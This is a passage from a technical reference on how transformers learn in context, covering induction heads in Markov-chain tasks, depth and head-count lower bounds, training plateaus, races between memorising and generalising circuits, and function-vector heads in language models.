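which is the code for AB, as required. Rajaraman and colleagues' sketch uses powers of 2 instead of 3. These also preserve the order, but the oldest state's share of the weight then falls towards one half as k grows, which makes it harder to pick out. With powers of 3, its share never falls below two thirds.

For ten states and any k, the design needs 63 numbers per vector, one fewer than in Gibson and colleagues' network. But the number of bits needed per weight grows with k.

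*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent reaches a nearly optimal loss on long sequences, but only for k = 1 and a simplified network. Training first adjusts how attention in the first layer depends on distance, then adjusts a single number that controls how sharp attention is in the second layer. The proof assumes that the MLP already works. The evidence for longer dependencies is experimental. In a network trained on chains of order 3, first-layer attention increased over the three previous positions and was close to zero beyond them, as in the construction.

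Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a limit on attention-only networks with one head per layer. If attention before the last layer depends only on position, two layers cannot do the matching for k of 4 or more, and three layers cannot do it for k of 6 or more. Their trained networks managed k up to 4 with two layers and up to 8 with three, which suggests that the MLPs and layer normalisation helped. For larger k, however, they saw attention patterns in trained networks that depended partly on the states, so the assumption about attention does not always hold.

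### Following a chain of look-ups

Some tasks require repeating an induction head's look-up several times, each time starting from the position the previous step reached. In the sequence BCABDA, the first step goes from the final A to the earlier A at position 3, then to the next token, the B at position 4. The second step goes from that B to the earlier B at position 1, then to the next token, C, which is the answer after two steps.

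The obvious method uses one layer to copy the previous token and another for each step, so k steps take k + 1 layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a much shallower method. All positions take their first step at the same time. In the next layer, each position looks up where its destination's first step led, which gives the result of two steps. Each further layer can double the number of steps, and k steps take ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers in total, with one head each.

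| Steps | One layer per step | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

When Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on this task, the models needed about as many layers as the theory predicts and learned a method similar to the one the researchers had constructed.

Their argument that far fewer layers would not be enough depends on a conjecture about networks of computers. Each computer can store only a small part of the input. In each round, all the computers process what they have, then exchange messages. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, provided that the transformer's width and number of heads grow more slowly than the length of the sequence.

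Computer scientists widely use, but have not proved, the conjecture that distinguishing a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points takes a number of rounds proportional to log N. Following the links around a ring is a chain of look-ups, so a transformer that could follow such chains with substantially fewer layers would give a faster method than the conjecture allows.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that does not depend on any conjecture. In its task, the prompt contains a series of tables, and the result of each look-up determines where to look in the next table. From the second look-up on, the network also needs information that comes only at the end of the prompt.

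For example, one table might list a hotel for every combination of city and month, and a later table might list the city each traveller is visiting. The prompt ends with a traveller and a month. A position in the travellers' table can attend back to the hotels, but not to the month, which comes later. The network therefore cannot combine the tables in advance, as the doubling method does, unless it stores an answer for every month. The actual task has too many possibilities for a small network to store.

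Chen and colleagues show that L layers are too few for L look-ups of this kind if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of heads per layer, d the width of each head, p the bits of precision and n the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, the required size grows only as a power of log n. So no fixed number of layers is enough for every such task, unless the network becomes much larger as the prompt grows.

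For a network of realistic size, the bound is extremely weak. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256, and one head, 64 numbers and 16 bits give a left side of 1,024, so the theorem would rule out this network only for prompts longer than about 10⁷⁷⁰ tokens. The theorem shows that depth matters for sufficiently long prompts, but it does not determine how many layers a particular trained model needs.

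The limit also depends on the direction of attention. In an encoder, a transformer whose positions can attend to both earlier and later ones, the tables can use the information at the end of the prompt, so the number of layers needs to grow only with log L. A transformer that writes out intermediate answers needs only one layer, because each answer becomes a new token that it can use for the next look-up.

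### Proofs for more than one layer

Chen and colleagues needed a new method because Alice and Bob may need a long message to calculate the output of even a small two-layer transformer. In an example from *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, the transformer has to check whether the two halves of an N-bit sequence are the same. If Alice has one half and Bob the other, they must exchange about N/2 bits to be sure of the answer.

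A two-layer transformer can check whether the two halves of a bit string are equal with a width and precision that grow only with log N. In the first layer, each position in the second half copies the corresponding bit from the first half, and the MLP compares the two bits. The second layer averages the results to detect any mismatch.

Chen and colleagues divide the prompt among L + 2 players instead of two. Each player has one table or one of the two final tokens, and each layer corresponds to a round of communication. A player can receive information only from players with earlier parts of the prompt, and the number of tokens it has limits how much it can receive. The tables become much shorter towards the end, so the later players cannot receive everything the earlier ones know.

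The proof shows that, after each round, the later players still cannot tell apart a large set of possible early tables. The set shrinks each round, but after L rounds it still contains two versions of the first table that require different answers. The last player has received the same messages for both, so the transformer must give the wrong answer for at least one.

This argument works because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. A similar bound for encoders would imply limits on Boolean circuits that computer scientists have been unable to prove for decades.

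### How many heads a single layer needs

Another way to measure what depth contributes is to count the heads a single layer would need instead. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) gives this number exactly for some tasks, in networks without MLPs. It proves that k heads can compute whether the number of 1s among k bits is odd or even, but not among k + 1 bits, however wide the network is and however precise its numbers are. (The first author is not the Rajaraman who worked on Markov chains.)

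The case of one head and two bits shows why. The network should prefer the answer 0 if the bits x and y are equal and 1 if they differ. Its preference for 0 is a fraction s(x, y)/d(x, y), where d is the total of the exponentiated attention scores and is therefore always positive. The numerator s is a sum of separate contributions from x, y and the final token, so

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

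For the answers to be right, both terms on the left must be zero or positive and both terms on the right must be negative, so the two sides cannot be equal. With k heads, the researchers put all the fractions over a common denominator, which makes each term in the numerator a product of k factors, each depending on at most one bit. With k + 1 bits, every term leaves out at least one bit, and a similar cancellation gives a contradiction.

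Two heads are enough to compute the XOR of two bits. The survey of earlier work in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) describes a solution by Viswanathan in which one head detects whether both bits are 1 and the other whether at least one is. Subtracting the first result from the second gives 1 only when the bits differ. The survey also cites a proof that two heads can select one of two tokens according to a third, but a single head cannot. That task resembles the symbolic version of IOI but is not identical to it, so Adhikari's finding that one head fails on symbolic IOI remains an experimental result.

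The method also applies to chains of look-ups. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye encode a sequence of bits so that following m links reveals whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A single attention layer therefore needs at least m heads for m look-ups. For 16 look-ups, one layer needs at least 16 heads, while Sanford and colleagues' construction uses six layers of one head each, plus MLPs. One layer may need far more heads than this bound, because the number of heads in the known one-layer solutions grows exponentially with m.

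One layer with 2ⁿ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, and almost all such functions need at least a constant times 2ⁿ/n² heads in one layer. The proof of this lower bound is a counting argument, so it does not identify a specific hard function. Nobody has yet found a specific family of functions that needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a moderate number in a few layers.

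These head counts apply only to networks without MLPs. With uniform attention, one head can average two bits to 0, ½ or 1, and an MLP can then output 1 only for ½. The MLP makes up for a missing head here, just as MLP1 does for chains of order k. The head counts therefore do not limit the one-layer network that Gibson and colleagues trained.

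## Which circuit training builds

A two-layer network can implement any of the four algorithms, and training determines which one it uses. The most abrupt change is from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time, then drops suddenly as the induction head forms.

### A simplified model of the induction head

To explain the drop, Gibson and colleagues built an attention-only model that can form a statistical induction head but is simple enough to analyse mathematically. Every training sequence comes from a new random chain, so there is nothing to memorise. The two attention blocks write to separate parts of the vector instead of adding to a shared sum. A learned bonus for each distance between positions replaces the rotation of queries and keys. There are no MLPs, and the output is a weighted average of four simple predictions:

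prediction = w_A·(current state) + w_B·(Att1's average of states) + w_C·(Att2's average of states) + w_D·(Att2's average of Att1's averages)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The first term predicts that the current state will repeat.

To compare a query with a key, attention would normally need a table of 100 scores, one for each combination of two states. But the ten states are interchangeable in the random chains, so training should change the scores of all matching pairs by one amount and those of all other pairs by another. Since a softmax depends only on differences between scores, each table can be replaced by one number, the difference between the matching and non-matching scores. The first layer has one such table, and the second has four, because its queries and its keys can each use either a position's own state or Att1's output there. These five numbers and the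 three independent weights in the average make eight parameters, plus the distance bonuses.

Gibson and colleagues did not force the tables into this form when they trained the model, but the matching scores did grow equally. Only two attention parameters mattered for the transition:

- **δ** is the bonus that Att1 gives to the previous position. It is one of the distance bonuses.
- **β** measures how strongly Att2 favours positions where Att1's output contains the current state. It is one of the eight parameters.

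These correspond to the two score advantages in the textbook induction head. The model reproduces that circuit if both become very large and w_C approaches 1.

### Why the loss stays flat

Both parameters start at zero, so both blocks spread their attention evenly. The last three predictions therefore match 1-Gen's, apart from 1-Gen's small prior. The first prediction is poor because a random chain stays in its current state only about one time in ten. Training quickly reduces w_A to zero and the other three weights settle at one third each, so the model now follows 1-Gen.

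To get from there to 2-Gen, the model needs both δ and β. Copying the previous state doesn't help if Att2 doesn't use the copy, and matching doesn't help if Att1's output is almost the same everywhere. The improvement is therefore roughly proportional to the product βδ. If both parameters are 0.01, the product is only 0.0001, which leaves training almost no slope to follow. The product is also positive when both parameters are negative, which would lead away from an induction head. Yet the trained models consistently moved toward one.

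A more careful calculation explains why. It reveals two weak biases in the data, each of which pushes one parameter upwards.

The bias in δ comes from chains returning to a state after two steps. The probability of such a return, averaged over the ten states, is about 10.8%, compared with 10% by chance. The excess comes from chains that stay in the same state for both steps. If the probability of staying once is p, the probability of staying twice is p², and the average of p² over random chains is greater than the square of the average p. The state before the current one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a random earlier state, so giving it more weight in Att1 helps. This benefit comes mainly through the term with weight w_B, which the finished 2-Gen circuit does not use.

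The bias in β comes from the running averages that Att1 computes before it has learned to copy. Suppose that B usually follows A and the current state is A. At an earlier position that holds B, the state just before it was probably an A, so Att1's average there contains slightly more As than usual. If Att2 favours positions with more As in their averages, it therefore gives slightly more weight to B. The extra A makes up only 1/i of the average at position i, but these contributions add up over the sequence to

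H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

where N is the sequence length. H grows roughly as the logarithm of N and is about 7.5 for N = 1,024. During the plateau, the two parameters grow at the rates

β: I·H / (3N)

δ: F / (3N)

F is the excess probability of returning after two steps, summed over the ten states, which is about 0.08. I measures how much the next state depends on the current one. For a single chain, it is the sum over current states c of

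π(c)² · [T(c→A)²/π(A) + T(c→B)²/π(B) + … − 1]

The bracket is zero if the probabilities after c match the stationary distribution, and positive otherwise. For the two-state chain at the start of this reference, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the sum is 0.12. In the experiments, I is the average over random chains.

Both rates contain a factor of 1/N, so the plateau is long. But the parameters grow steadily throughout it, even though the loss hardly changes, so leaving the plateau does not depend on a random fluctuation.

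### Why the loss then drops

Attention depends exponentially on its scores. At position 256, the previous position gets about 1% of Att1's weight when δ is 1, 18% when δ is 4, and 81% when δ is 7.

The two parameters also reinforce each other, since matching in Att2 helps more when Att1 copies the previous state clearly, and a clear copy helps more when Att2 matches strongly. The prediction from Att2's average improves, so w_C rises and the other weights fall. Once β and δ are both around 1, the loss falls steeply until the model reaches 2-Gen.

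### Tests of this explanation

If the explanation is right, removing the bias in δ should change how δ grows. Gibson and colleagues removed it by generating each sequence as usual and then redrawing its second-to-last state. This breaks the link between that state and the one the model has to predict, but leaves the rest of the sequence almost unchanged. β should still grow in proportion to training time, but δ should now grow only through its connection with β, at a rate proportional to β, and so in proportion to the square of training time. In the simplified model, doubling the training time during the plateau doubled δ with ordinary data and roughly quadrupled it with the redrawn state, as predicted.

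The theory also predicts how long the plateau lasts. β grows faster than δ, so it largely determines when the drop comes, and the waiting time should be proportional to N/log N. Quadrupling the number of states from 256 to 1,024 should therefore make the wait about 3.2 times as long. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this relationship in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without MLP1, both of which predicted only the state after a sequence of fixed length. If a network learns to predict at every position, the early positions provide a stronger training signal, and the waiting time should grow as N/(log N)². The same increase would then make the wait only about 2.6 times as long.

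To see how far these predictions extend, Gibson and colleagues restored the learned embeddings, the query, key and value matrices, and a final MLP.

| Position method | Training method | Effect of sequence length on the waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance bonuses | plain gradient descent | as predicted |
| Learned distance bonuses | AdamW | almost none when predicting at every position |
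| Rotary | AdamW | does not follow the prediction |

AdamW, a common training method, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a weaker gradient does not necessarily lead to smaller updates. This can cancel the effect of sequence length. With sequences of fixed length, the waiting time under AdamW still depended on N, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to noise from small batches. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys, which mixes position with the content of the vectors in a way the theory does not cover.

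The initial attention weights also matter. When they were large, δ grew roughly with the square of time even on ordinary data, because β grew so fast that its effect on δ dominated. When they were small, neither parameter followed the simple growth laws.

The main networks used both AdamW and rotary positions. The theory therefore plausibly explains the sudden drop in those networks, but its formula for the waiting time does not apply to them.

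### Plateaus at partial solutions

Training can pause at several partial solutions before it reaches the complete one. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two attention layers and a final MLP on sequences of four labelled examples followed by an unlabelled item. Each sequence came from one of three tasks, which assigned labels to the items differently. The unlabelled item did not have to appear among the examples, so the network could not rely on copying its label and had to work out which task the examples came from.

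| Stage | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the new item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | the new item and the labels in the context | about 75% |
| 3 | the new item and complete pairs of items and labels | 100% |

The second stage works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, one that would label the new item red and one that would label it blue, and neither gives two items the same label. If red appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be blue. The network can use this shortcut without matching labels to examples.

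In the third stage, the first layer combines each item with its label, and the second layer reads the pairs. As in the Markov networks, the complete solution needs both layers to work together, but the network can reach a partial solution without forming pairs.

Circuits can change abruptly even when accuracy rises smoothly. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the network several attention heads, different heads could develop different circuits in parallel. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed suddenly.

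### A race between memorising and counting

In the simplified model, every sequence has a new chain. With a fixed set of K chains, the network can also memorise them, so 1-Mem competes with 2-Gen. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the time 2-Gen takes to form hardly depends on K. The threshold K1*, about 94 chains in the main experiment, would then be the number of chains above which 2-Gen forms first.

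Gibson and colleagues describe this race as if the network averaged the predictions of two circuits:

prediction = θ·(2-Gen's prediction) + (1 − θ)·(1-Mem's prediction)

The gate θ is between 0 and 1. Training changes it in proportion to

(2-Gen's probability for the actual next state) − (1-Mem's probability for that state)

Suppose 1-Mem has partly formed and gives the actual next state a probability of 0.3, while the unfinished 2-Gen circuit gives it 0.1. The gate then moves towards 1-Mem. This slows the development of 2-Gen, because the gradient that would improve it contains a factor of θ. If θ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, that factor shrinks to a fifth. If the gate changes faster than the circuits, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

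The results near the threshold fit this description. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds on 94 chains. Some reached 2-Gen early, while others had not reached it after 50,000 steps.

They then changed how fast the networks learned each circuit separately. To slow down 2-Gen, they reduced the gradient on Att1's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This did not change how the networks calculated predictions. They trained the networks for ten times as long to allow for the slower learning. K1* roughly doubled.

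To speed up memorising, they learned a vector for each chain and added the matching one to MLP2's input, so the network no longer had to identify the chain from the sequence. This raised K1* about tenfold. In separate checks, the added vector sped up 1-Mem with few chains but did not affect the timing of 2-Gen with many chains. Reducing the gradient delayed 2-Gen but not 1-Mem.

Slowing the circuit gives stronger evidence for a race than revealing the chain does, because it changes neither what the network can store nor how well a finished circuit can predict. Revealing the chain speeds up memorising, but it also removes the uncertainty that makes 1-Mem worse as K grows, so part of the tenfold increase could come from greater accuracy rather than speed.

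The equation also simplifies by treating the circuits as having separate parameters. Both use Att1, but 1-Mem needs it to average the context, while 2-Gen needs it to copy the previous state. Each block has only one head, so progress towards one attention pattern directly undoes the other.

### An earlier version of the race

The idea of a race comes from a simpler experiment. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer network to give an item one of two labels. The context contained 100 labelled examples, always including the item itself, so the network could copy the label with attention or memorise it in the MLP. One layer was enough for copying because each token contained both an item and its label.

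The network memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items in the training data and learned to copy when there were far more. To analyse this, Nguyen and Reddy built a reduced model that adds the scores from attention and the MLP. Early in training, the parameters for copying grow at rates proportional to

(average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label) / (number of examples in the context)

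Memorising therefore slows the development of copying by removing the errors that copying could correct. If the MLP memorises every label before copying develops, the probability in the numerator falls to zero and copying never develops. If the MLP lacks the capacity to memorise every label, copying always develops eventually.

In this model, the time to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial parameters. Networks with slightly different starting weights can therefore learn different solutions when the number of items is close to the threshold. This may also help explain the split between the Markov networks trained on 94 chains, although nobody has derived the same result for them.

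Here, as in the Markov data, a weak bias gives only a small advantage by itself but starts the growth of a much more useful circuit. If the labels in the context are random, one usually occurs slightly more often, and the correct answer is slightly more likely to be that label. This pushes the network towards copying. When the theory assumes exactly equal numbers of both labels, the push disappears, and some starting weights lead to a worse solution.

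### Why 2-Gen can disappear

The first circuit to form may not be the one with the lowest possible loss. Between K1* and K2*, 2-Gen forms first, but 2-Mem would predict the training chains better. Training therefore gradually moves the model towards 2-Mem, which eventually replaces 2-Gen. The change is slow because 2-Gen has already removed most of the error.

A lack of capacity cannot explain why these networks generalise at first, because they later switch to 2-Mem. They had the capacity to memorise their training chains all along, at least well enough for 2-Mem to replace 2-Gen.

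Generalisation can disappear for other reasons. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying gives the right answer as reliably as memorising, so a lower loss does not explain why copying disappears. They attribute it to regularisation, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. Once the MLP has memorised the labels, the network can lose its attention circuit without making more errors. In their one-layer transformer, copying disappeared only when the penalty was stronger for attention than for the MLP.

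### Thresholds without a race

A threshold in the number of training tasks does not by itself show that two circuits are competing during training. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) reports such a threshold in a model whose final weights do not depend on the course of training. Each sequence contains examples of a linear function with d inputs, and the model must predict the function's value for a new input. The model uses attention without a softmax, which reduces it to a single matrix of d × (d + 1) weights. The best weights come directly from a formula for ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model while keeping the weights small.

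This solution does well on the functions in its training data, but it does well on new ones only if the training data contains many functions. The number required grows in proportion to d. One reason is that fewer than d functions do not cover all the directions in which a function can vary. The fitted weights can specialise in the directions that occur in training, but a new function usually lies partly outside them.

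Gibson and colleagues cite this work as a case where the transition looks like a capacity limit. They argue that in the Markov networks, speed sets the threshold K1* and capacity probably sets K2*. The evidence that speed sets K1* is strong, because slowing one circuit moved the threshold. Lu and colleagues' result does not contradict this, since their model has no separate circuits that could form at different speeds. But it does mean that researchers have to vary the speed of learning, not just the number of tasks, to find out whether a threshold depends on which circuit forms faster.

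### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the same changes without describing any circuits. Their formula for how much a network relies on memorising starts from two assumptions: evidence accumulates more slowly as training goes on, and networks prefer simpler solutions. The log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor after t training steps are

g · t^(1−a) · (its advantage in loss) − (its disadvantage in complexity)

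Here g and a are constants fitted to the networks' outputs, and a third constant sets the weight given to complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed for each predictor and taking the smallest size. The memorising predictor has to include the training tasks, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows.

Early in training, t is small and complexity dominates, which favours the generalising predictor unless there are few tasks. Later, the better fit of the memorising predictor outweighs its complexity. The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

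t = [disadvantage in complexity / (g · advantage in loss)]^(1/(1−a))

If a is 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio in brackets makes the wait four times as long. The formula therefore predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the wait, and the networks behaved this way in the task of drawing balls from urns. If there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, the advantage in loss approaches zero and the wait can become infinite.

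The formula also fitted networks of different sizes. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, and their fitted penalty for complexity was smaller. The formula describes well when generalisation appears and how long it lasts, but its constants include the effects of much that the circuit experiments are meant to explain. For example, reducing the gradient on one attention pattern doubled K1* in the Markov networks, although it changes neither the loss nor the complexity of the two ideal predictors. The formula could fit this result only with different constants.

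Wurgaft and colleagues expect that the formula would cover the four Markov algorithms if it included the choice between single states and pairs. It would then have to account for the plateau before 2-Gen, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to two layers having to change together.

### Circuits that help each other

Competing circuits can also share parts. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two images with labels, followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The network could label the third image in two ways:

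- It could find the matching image in the context and copy its label.
- It could recall the correct label from training, find that label in the context and copy it.

Swapping the two labels in the context distinguishes these strategies, because the first then gives the swapped label and the second still gives the label from training. The network started with the first strategy and later switched to the second.

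Most of the change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads kept copying labels. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer and readout from earlier in training with their final versions, the network's behavior barely changed, except during the initial plateau.

The shared second layer helped the first strategy to form. When labels changed from sequence to sequence, only the first strategy could work, and the network learned it very slowly. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer and readout from a network at the end of ordinary training. These parts could even come from a network whose data had allowed only the second strategy, as long as that network had seen between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Parts taken much earlier or later in training did not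 help. The second strategy could also block the first. Once the second had fully formed, the first did not appear, even when the data allowed both.

Singh and colleagues captured this pattern in a small mathematical model in which two mechanisms share some parts and compete over another. The faster mechanism forms first but disappears if the slower one can reach a lower loss. Based on the model, they expected the first strategy to last if it were as accurate as the second. To test this, they made the matching image in the context identical to the third image, instead of a different drawing of the same character. The first strategy then persisted, and the same change also preserved it in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

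The Markov circuits also share parts, but in the opposite layer. 2-Gen and 2-Mem both form pairs in the first layer and differ in how the second layer uses them. An existing induction head might therefore help 2-Mem by supplying the pairs, but it might also slow 2-Mem by leaving little error to correct. Gibson and colleagues' interventions concern the earlier race between 2-Gen and 1-Mem, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

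## What the two-layer result implies for reading larger models

### One component can serve several algorithms

In both 2-Gen and 2-Mem, Att1 first copies the previous state. A researcher who found only this block would know that the network uses pairs of consecutive states, but not whether it counts them or uses them to recognise a stored chain. The difference is in Att2, which matches the current state when the network counts pairs and averages over the whole context when it recognises a chain.

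Some components indicate which algorithm a network uses. Induction attention in Att2 marks 2-Gen so reliably that Gibson and colleagues used it to measure K1*. But they could rely on it only because they had already compared the networks' predictions with those of the four predictors. The absence of induction attention would be only weak evidence against 2-Gen, since a network whose Att2 has to attend uniformly can still reach 2-Gen.

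Park and colleagues expected networks with one head to switch between algorithms more sharply than networks with 16, but the map of phases hardly changed. They suspect that a single head can support several algorithms at once by using different parts of the residual stream.

The same problem has affected research on language models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. Removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy, but this did not by itself show that the models learn from examples by induction, because induction heads also tend to score highly as function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads had about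 the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so a high induction score does not show which of a head's effects matters for a task.

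### What a small test bed can miss

The one-layer Markov network never learned 2-Gen or 2-Mem. A two-layer network without MLPs can form an induction head, but it has no good way to encode pairs for 2-Mem. Researchers who studied only such networks could easily conclude that transformers don't recognise stored chains from pairs. Much of the early work on induction heads used networks without MLPs, which made task recognition heads hard to discover.

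Those simplifications also made induction heads easy to discover, and Olsson and colleagues later found heads that behave the same way in a 40-layer model. A small model can therefore show that a mechanism is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent or unimportant in larger models.

Even modest changes to a small network's architecture can affect which algorithm it learns. The MLPs in Park and colleagues' networks normally expand each vector to four times its width. When the MLPs instead reduced it to a quarter of its width, memorising became harder and 2-Gen appeared with as few as 32 chains. With MLPs 16 times as wide as the vectors, a network trained on 64 chains never showed 2-Gen. Replacing rotary positions with learned ones raised the number of chains needed for 2-Gen from 64 to 256.

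Size also mattered in the language models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. In the smallest, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on learning from examples, and the effects differed only in larger models. They suggest that a model with 70 million parameters may be too small to develop strong function-vector heads. However, Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, also had low function-vector scores, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

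### The smallest circuit may not be the one a model uses

A proof or a hand-built network shows what is enough for a task, but trained networks often do something else. The induction head in the Markov network runs through MLP1, which the textbook version does not need, and GPT-2 uses 26 heads for indirect object identification, although two can solve a symbolic version of the task. So the finding that two layers suffice for all four Markov algorithms does not mean that a 40-layer model uses two of its layers for the same purpose.

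A simple circuit can still suggest what to test in a larger or messier model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from small transformers trained on Python code with most weights set to zero. One model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One of its attention heads spread its attention almost evenly over the context, as Att1 does in 1-Gen, and averaged a signal that marked opening brackets. A head in a later layer turned this average into a yes-or-no answer.

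This circuit should fail on long lists because the average shrinks as the context grows. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1. A nested list with two among 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so it looks less nested than the flat one.

The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary dense models of similar ability, in which most weights are not zero, made the same mistake. This suggests that they also rely on some kind of average, but they may not use the same circuit, since other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

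### Whether a model stores or infers

On a long sequence from a training chain, 2-Gen and 2-Mem give nearly the same predictions. High accuracy on familiar data therefore cannot show whether a network has stored the chain or is estimating its probabilities from the context.

Even on familiar data, how quickly a model's predictions improve within a sequence is a clue to which algorithm it uses, because 2-Mem needs far fewer states than 2-Gen to predict well. But to use this clue, researchers need to know how fast each ideal predictor improves, which they can calculate for Markov chains but not for most language tasks. Testing on new data is more direct, but language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to be sure any data are new.

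Randomly generated Markov chains avoid this difficulty. Park and colleagues gave such chains to three versions of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They wrote the ten states as digits separated by commas and compared the models' probabilities for the next digit with the true transition probabilities. Even when the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the models' accuracy was between that of 1-Gen and 2-Gen, and larger models did better. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence came from a Markov process improved its predictions considerably.

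The models cannot have memorised these chains, so they must have learned something about the order of the digits from the context. Park and colleagues did not determine how. An induction head with imprecise attention would give predictions between 1-Gen and 2-Gen, as in the earlier example with β = 2, and so would a model that combined separate estimates from single states and pairs.

### Task vectors in language models

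Researchers had found signs of task vectors in language models before anyone traced the 2-Mem circuit. In 2023, two groups independently showed that a model can represent the task in its prompt as a single vector. Hendel and colleagues called it a task vector, and Todd and colleagues called it a function vector. A vector taken from prompts like "hot, cold; tall, short; fast," can make the model answer a new prompt with opposites, even when that prompt contains no useful examples.

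Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' method to find the heads that produce these vectors:

1. Average each head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

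The head's function-vector score is this increase averaged over tasks. Yin and Steinhardt then added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

The experiment resembles task-vector patching in the Markov networks, since both take information about the task from one context and apply it to an input from another. Both show that the model represents the task at least partly separately from the current input. But finding a function vector does not show how the model builds it or how later layers use it. Gibson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet found a circuit for this in large language models.

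They propose the task recognition head as a guide to what to look for in larger models. Early layers would encode pieces of the context, later ones would pool these codes into a vector, and the last ones would use the vector to process the current input. Some evidence fits this description. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes middle-layer heads whose outputs can be regarded as function vectors. These heads attend mainly to the last item of each example in the prompt, where earlier layers could have gathered information about the whole example. That would resemble Att2 averaging the codes for pairs. But it is unclear whether the information at these positions is a nonlinear code like the one MLP1 computes.

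Finding a function vector also does not show whether the model recognises a task it already knows or works out a new one. Both are possible in principle, because the task recognition head can generalise if its vector is wide enough and its training data are varied enough.

### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven models from the Pythia family. The table combines these results with those from removing heads. When they removed heads of one kind, they left the top 2% of heads of the other kind in place.

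| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Usual location | early to middle layers | slightly deeper |
| Appear in training (out of 143,000 steps) | around step 1,000 | around step 16,000 |
| Effect of removal on learning from examples (models above 1 billion parameters) | similar to removing random heads | large |
| Effect of removal on the improvement from the 50th to the 500th token (models above 345 million parameters) | larger | smaller |

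Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. This would explain why learning from examples began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards, but it doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

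Function-vector heads may instead combine induction with something else, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads over several functions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores still strongly affect accuracy. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would test their own explanation more directly.

The Markov networks change in a similar way between K1* and K2*, where a task recognition head replaces an induction head. But they also get worse at predicting new chains. The language-model results show no comparable loss, so the two changes may not have a common cause.

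### Tracing individual predictions with attribution graphs

Removing connections between whole blocks reveals little in a large model, because a single block takes part in many unrelated computations. Even single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses features, which are learned units that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

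The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, obtained the features by training an additional network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training keeps most features inactive on any given token. In the largest of these networks trained for an 18-layer model, an average of about 88 of the 10 million features were active per token.

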